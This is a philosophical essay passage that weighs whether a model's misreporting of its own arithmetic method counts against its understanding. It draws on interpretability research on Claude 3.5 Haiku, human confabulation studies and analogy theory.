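Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic model from the research on line breaks, adds 36 and 59. They found two paths that run side by side:

| | Estimating path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| What it uses | One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
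| What it finds | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found that Haiku had used the same two paths as before. They explain that Haiku learned to describe sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process.

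A sceptic might argue:

1. Nothing that misdescribes how it reached an answer understood the question.
2. Haiku misdescribed how it reached 95.
3. So Haiku didn't understand the question.

People are a counterexample to line 1. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

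Nisbett and Wilson think that when people explain a choice, they rely on general ideas about what usually causes such choices rather than observing what caused this one. In another experiment, participants read a job application and judged the applicant. The researchers varied details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at her interview. The participants then said how each detail had affected their judgments, and outsiders who hadn't read the application guessed what the effects would be. The table shows the correlations.

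| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses | Participants' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The participants' reports closely matched the outsiders' guesses, even where the reports had little to do with the real effects. Haiku's answer looks very similar, because it described how people usually add rather than what Haiku had done.

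The stockings study is open to other interpretations. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that the position of the last pair may have made it look brighter to some people. Someone who said she chose that pair for its brightness would then be giving her real reason, even though it was no brighter than the others. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

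An experiment in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* is harder to explain away. People chose between two jams, then tasted their choice again and explained it. Sometimes the experimenters secretly gave them the other jam instead. More than half the time, people didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing the jam they had rejected.

People may also misreport how they do arithmetic. In *Give or Take*, adults said they had solved about 63% of additions by remembering the answer and about 24% by counting. But *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting* (Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2020) defends the theory that adults solve small sums by counting very quickly and automatically. If the theory is right, some people who think they remembered an answer actually counted. People who make mistakes like these still understand the questions,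 so line 1 is false.

### What the likeness leaves unsupported

A defender of the model might use the comparison as positive evidence, arguing that people misreport their methods and understand sums, so Haiku, which also misreports its methods, probably understands them too. This argument does poorly when judged by the four conditions.

*The connection.* Misreporting their methods doesn't help people understand sums. Like the ice on Mars, this shared trait does nothing to produce the understanding the defender wants to infer. The defender would do better to point out that Haiku described carrying correctly, since it must have learned something about how carrying works to do so. But that is a different likeness and needs its own test.

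People can sometimes report what influenced their choices much more accurately than Nisbett and Wilson's results suggest. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent and then said how much each of nine features, such as size and kitchen quality, had mattered. Their reports had an average correlation of 0.80 with the importance that the researchers calculated from the choices. The correlation was 0.17 lower for observers who saw the same choices and earned money for accuracy. In a similar experiment with films, people's own reports were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.57, but the observers' correlation was 0.25 lower than that.

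The people who made the choices therefore seem to have known something about their own thinking that outsiders couldn't infer, although only about a third of those choosing homes correctly identified their whole method. Haiku's answer about carrying gives no sign of similar knowledge. The sceptic's line 1 still fails, since a counterexample requires only that people sometimes misreport their own thinking.

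Nisbett and Wilson also limited their doubts to reports about causes. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* quotes their view that people know what they are attending to and what sensations they are having. So even if Haiku and people were equally bad at explaining their answers, that would be no reason to think Haiku has sensations.

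A comparison depends on the level at which it describes the two systems. Lindsey and colleagues traced a procedure inside Haiku. Nisbett and Wilson changed what people saw and recorded what they chose, which shows what influenced a choice but not the steps that led to it. The description "misdescribes what led to its answer" can apply to both Haiku and people. That they add by the same procedure is a much stronger claim, and nobody can check it properly while researchers disagree about how adults add even small numbers.

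Systems that misreport their own methods without understanding anything are easy to find. For example, a program could look up every sum in a stored table and then print a standard paragraph about carrying the 1. It would misreport its method every time.

### If nobody knows which properties matter

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows which properties of the brain produce understanding, so we can't tell whether a likeness between a brain and a machine is relevant. Hesse's causal condition would exclude arguments from such a likeness, because it requires causal knowledge of the familiar case, here the brain.

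In 1785 Thomas Reid pointed out that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, receive its light and rotate, and that some have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too had inhabitants. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because we know so little about which other properties of the planets might matter. Similarly, brains are the only things that everyone agrees can understand, and we know little about which of their properties matter for understanding.

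Easwaran's review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* remarks that people typically use analogies when they don't yet understand a subject well enough for stronger arguments. We therefore shouldn't give up on analogy just because we understand a subject poorly, but our poor understanding is a good reason to expect little from a general argument that a machine understands because it resembles a brain.

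The objection also weakens many arguments against machines. A sceptic who says that a model can't understand because it has no body, or because it doesn't learn as children do, is claiming to know which properties matter. But the brain can still serve as a counterexample, because we can know that brains understand and consist of cells passing signals without knowing how those cells produce understanding.

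Researchers can often find out what matters for a particular ability without knowing what produces understanding in general. Some of their evidence comes from brain injuries, such as those that take away language but spare mathematics.

Studies of learning can show that a difference between people and models matters less than it seems to. For example, the experiments with blind adults showed that lack of sight alone doesn't prevent reasoning about colour. A sceptic who thinks a model can't reason about colour needs to name some other difference.

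Researchers can also intervene in a model. When Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues replaced its internal features for Texas with those for California, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku works out the state as a step in finding the capital.

The same method identified a feature inside Haiku that responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature was also active when Haiku predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995, the year of that volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998. So Haiku uses the same step for sums and for citations, which don't mention addition.

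This supports a narrow claim about reliable competence, that Haiku has an addition procedure it can use in unfamiliar settings. The claim needs no comparison with the brain. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton argues that a good analogy depends on particular facts about the things compared, and that more elaborate general rules can't fix the problems with analogy. Once researchers have such facts about a model, they may no longer need the brain as evidence.

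Changing the task can also help explain a failure. Keller and Eisenmann report that many errors on the modified belief tests disappeared when researchers spelled out the consequences of changes such as making the bag transparent. This suggests that the models often failed because they lacked knowledge about transparent bags, not because they couldn't represent a person's beliefs.

Other tests have counted against a model. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a model that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The model predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to work out the force of gravity, its answers implied different laws for different parts of the data. All the orbits followed Newton's laws, so the model had learned to predict them without finding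 the principle behind them.

To conclude that the model understood nothing about planets would prove too much, because the same reasoning would apply to Ptolemy's followers, who predicted planetary positions for a thousand years without a law of gravity and understood a good deal about the sky. The Transmitter replies that Ptolemy at least worked from a principle, that heavenly bodies move in perfect circles. That is a fair distinction, but the experiment tested only whether the model had found Newton's law.

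Research on the internal workings of models is still limited. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. The reply also works much better for some senses of "understanding" than for others. An experiment can show whether a model has a general method for adding, because having one affects its answers. But if understanding is an inner state of the kind people have, a changed answer doesn't show whether the model has that state, so the objection still stands.
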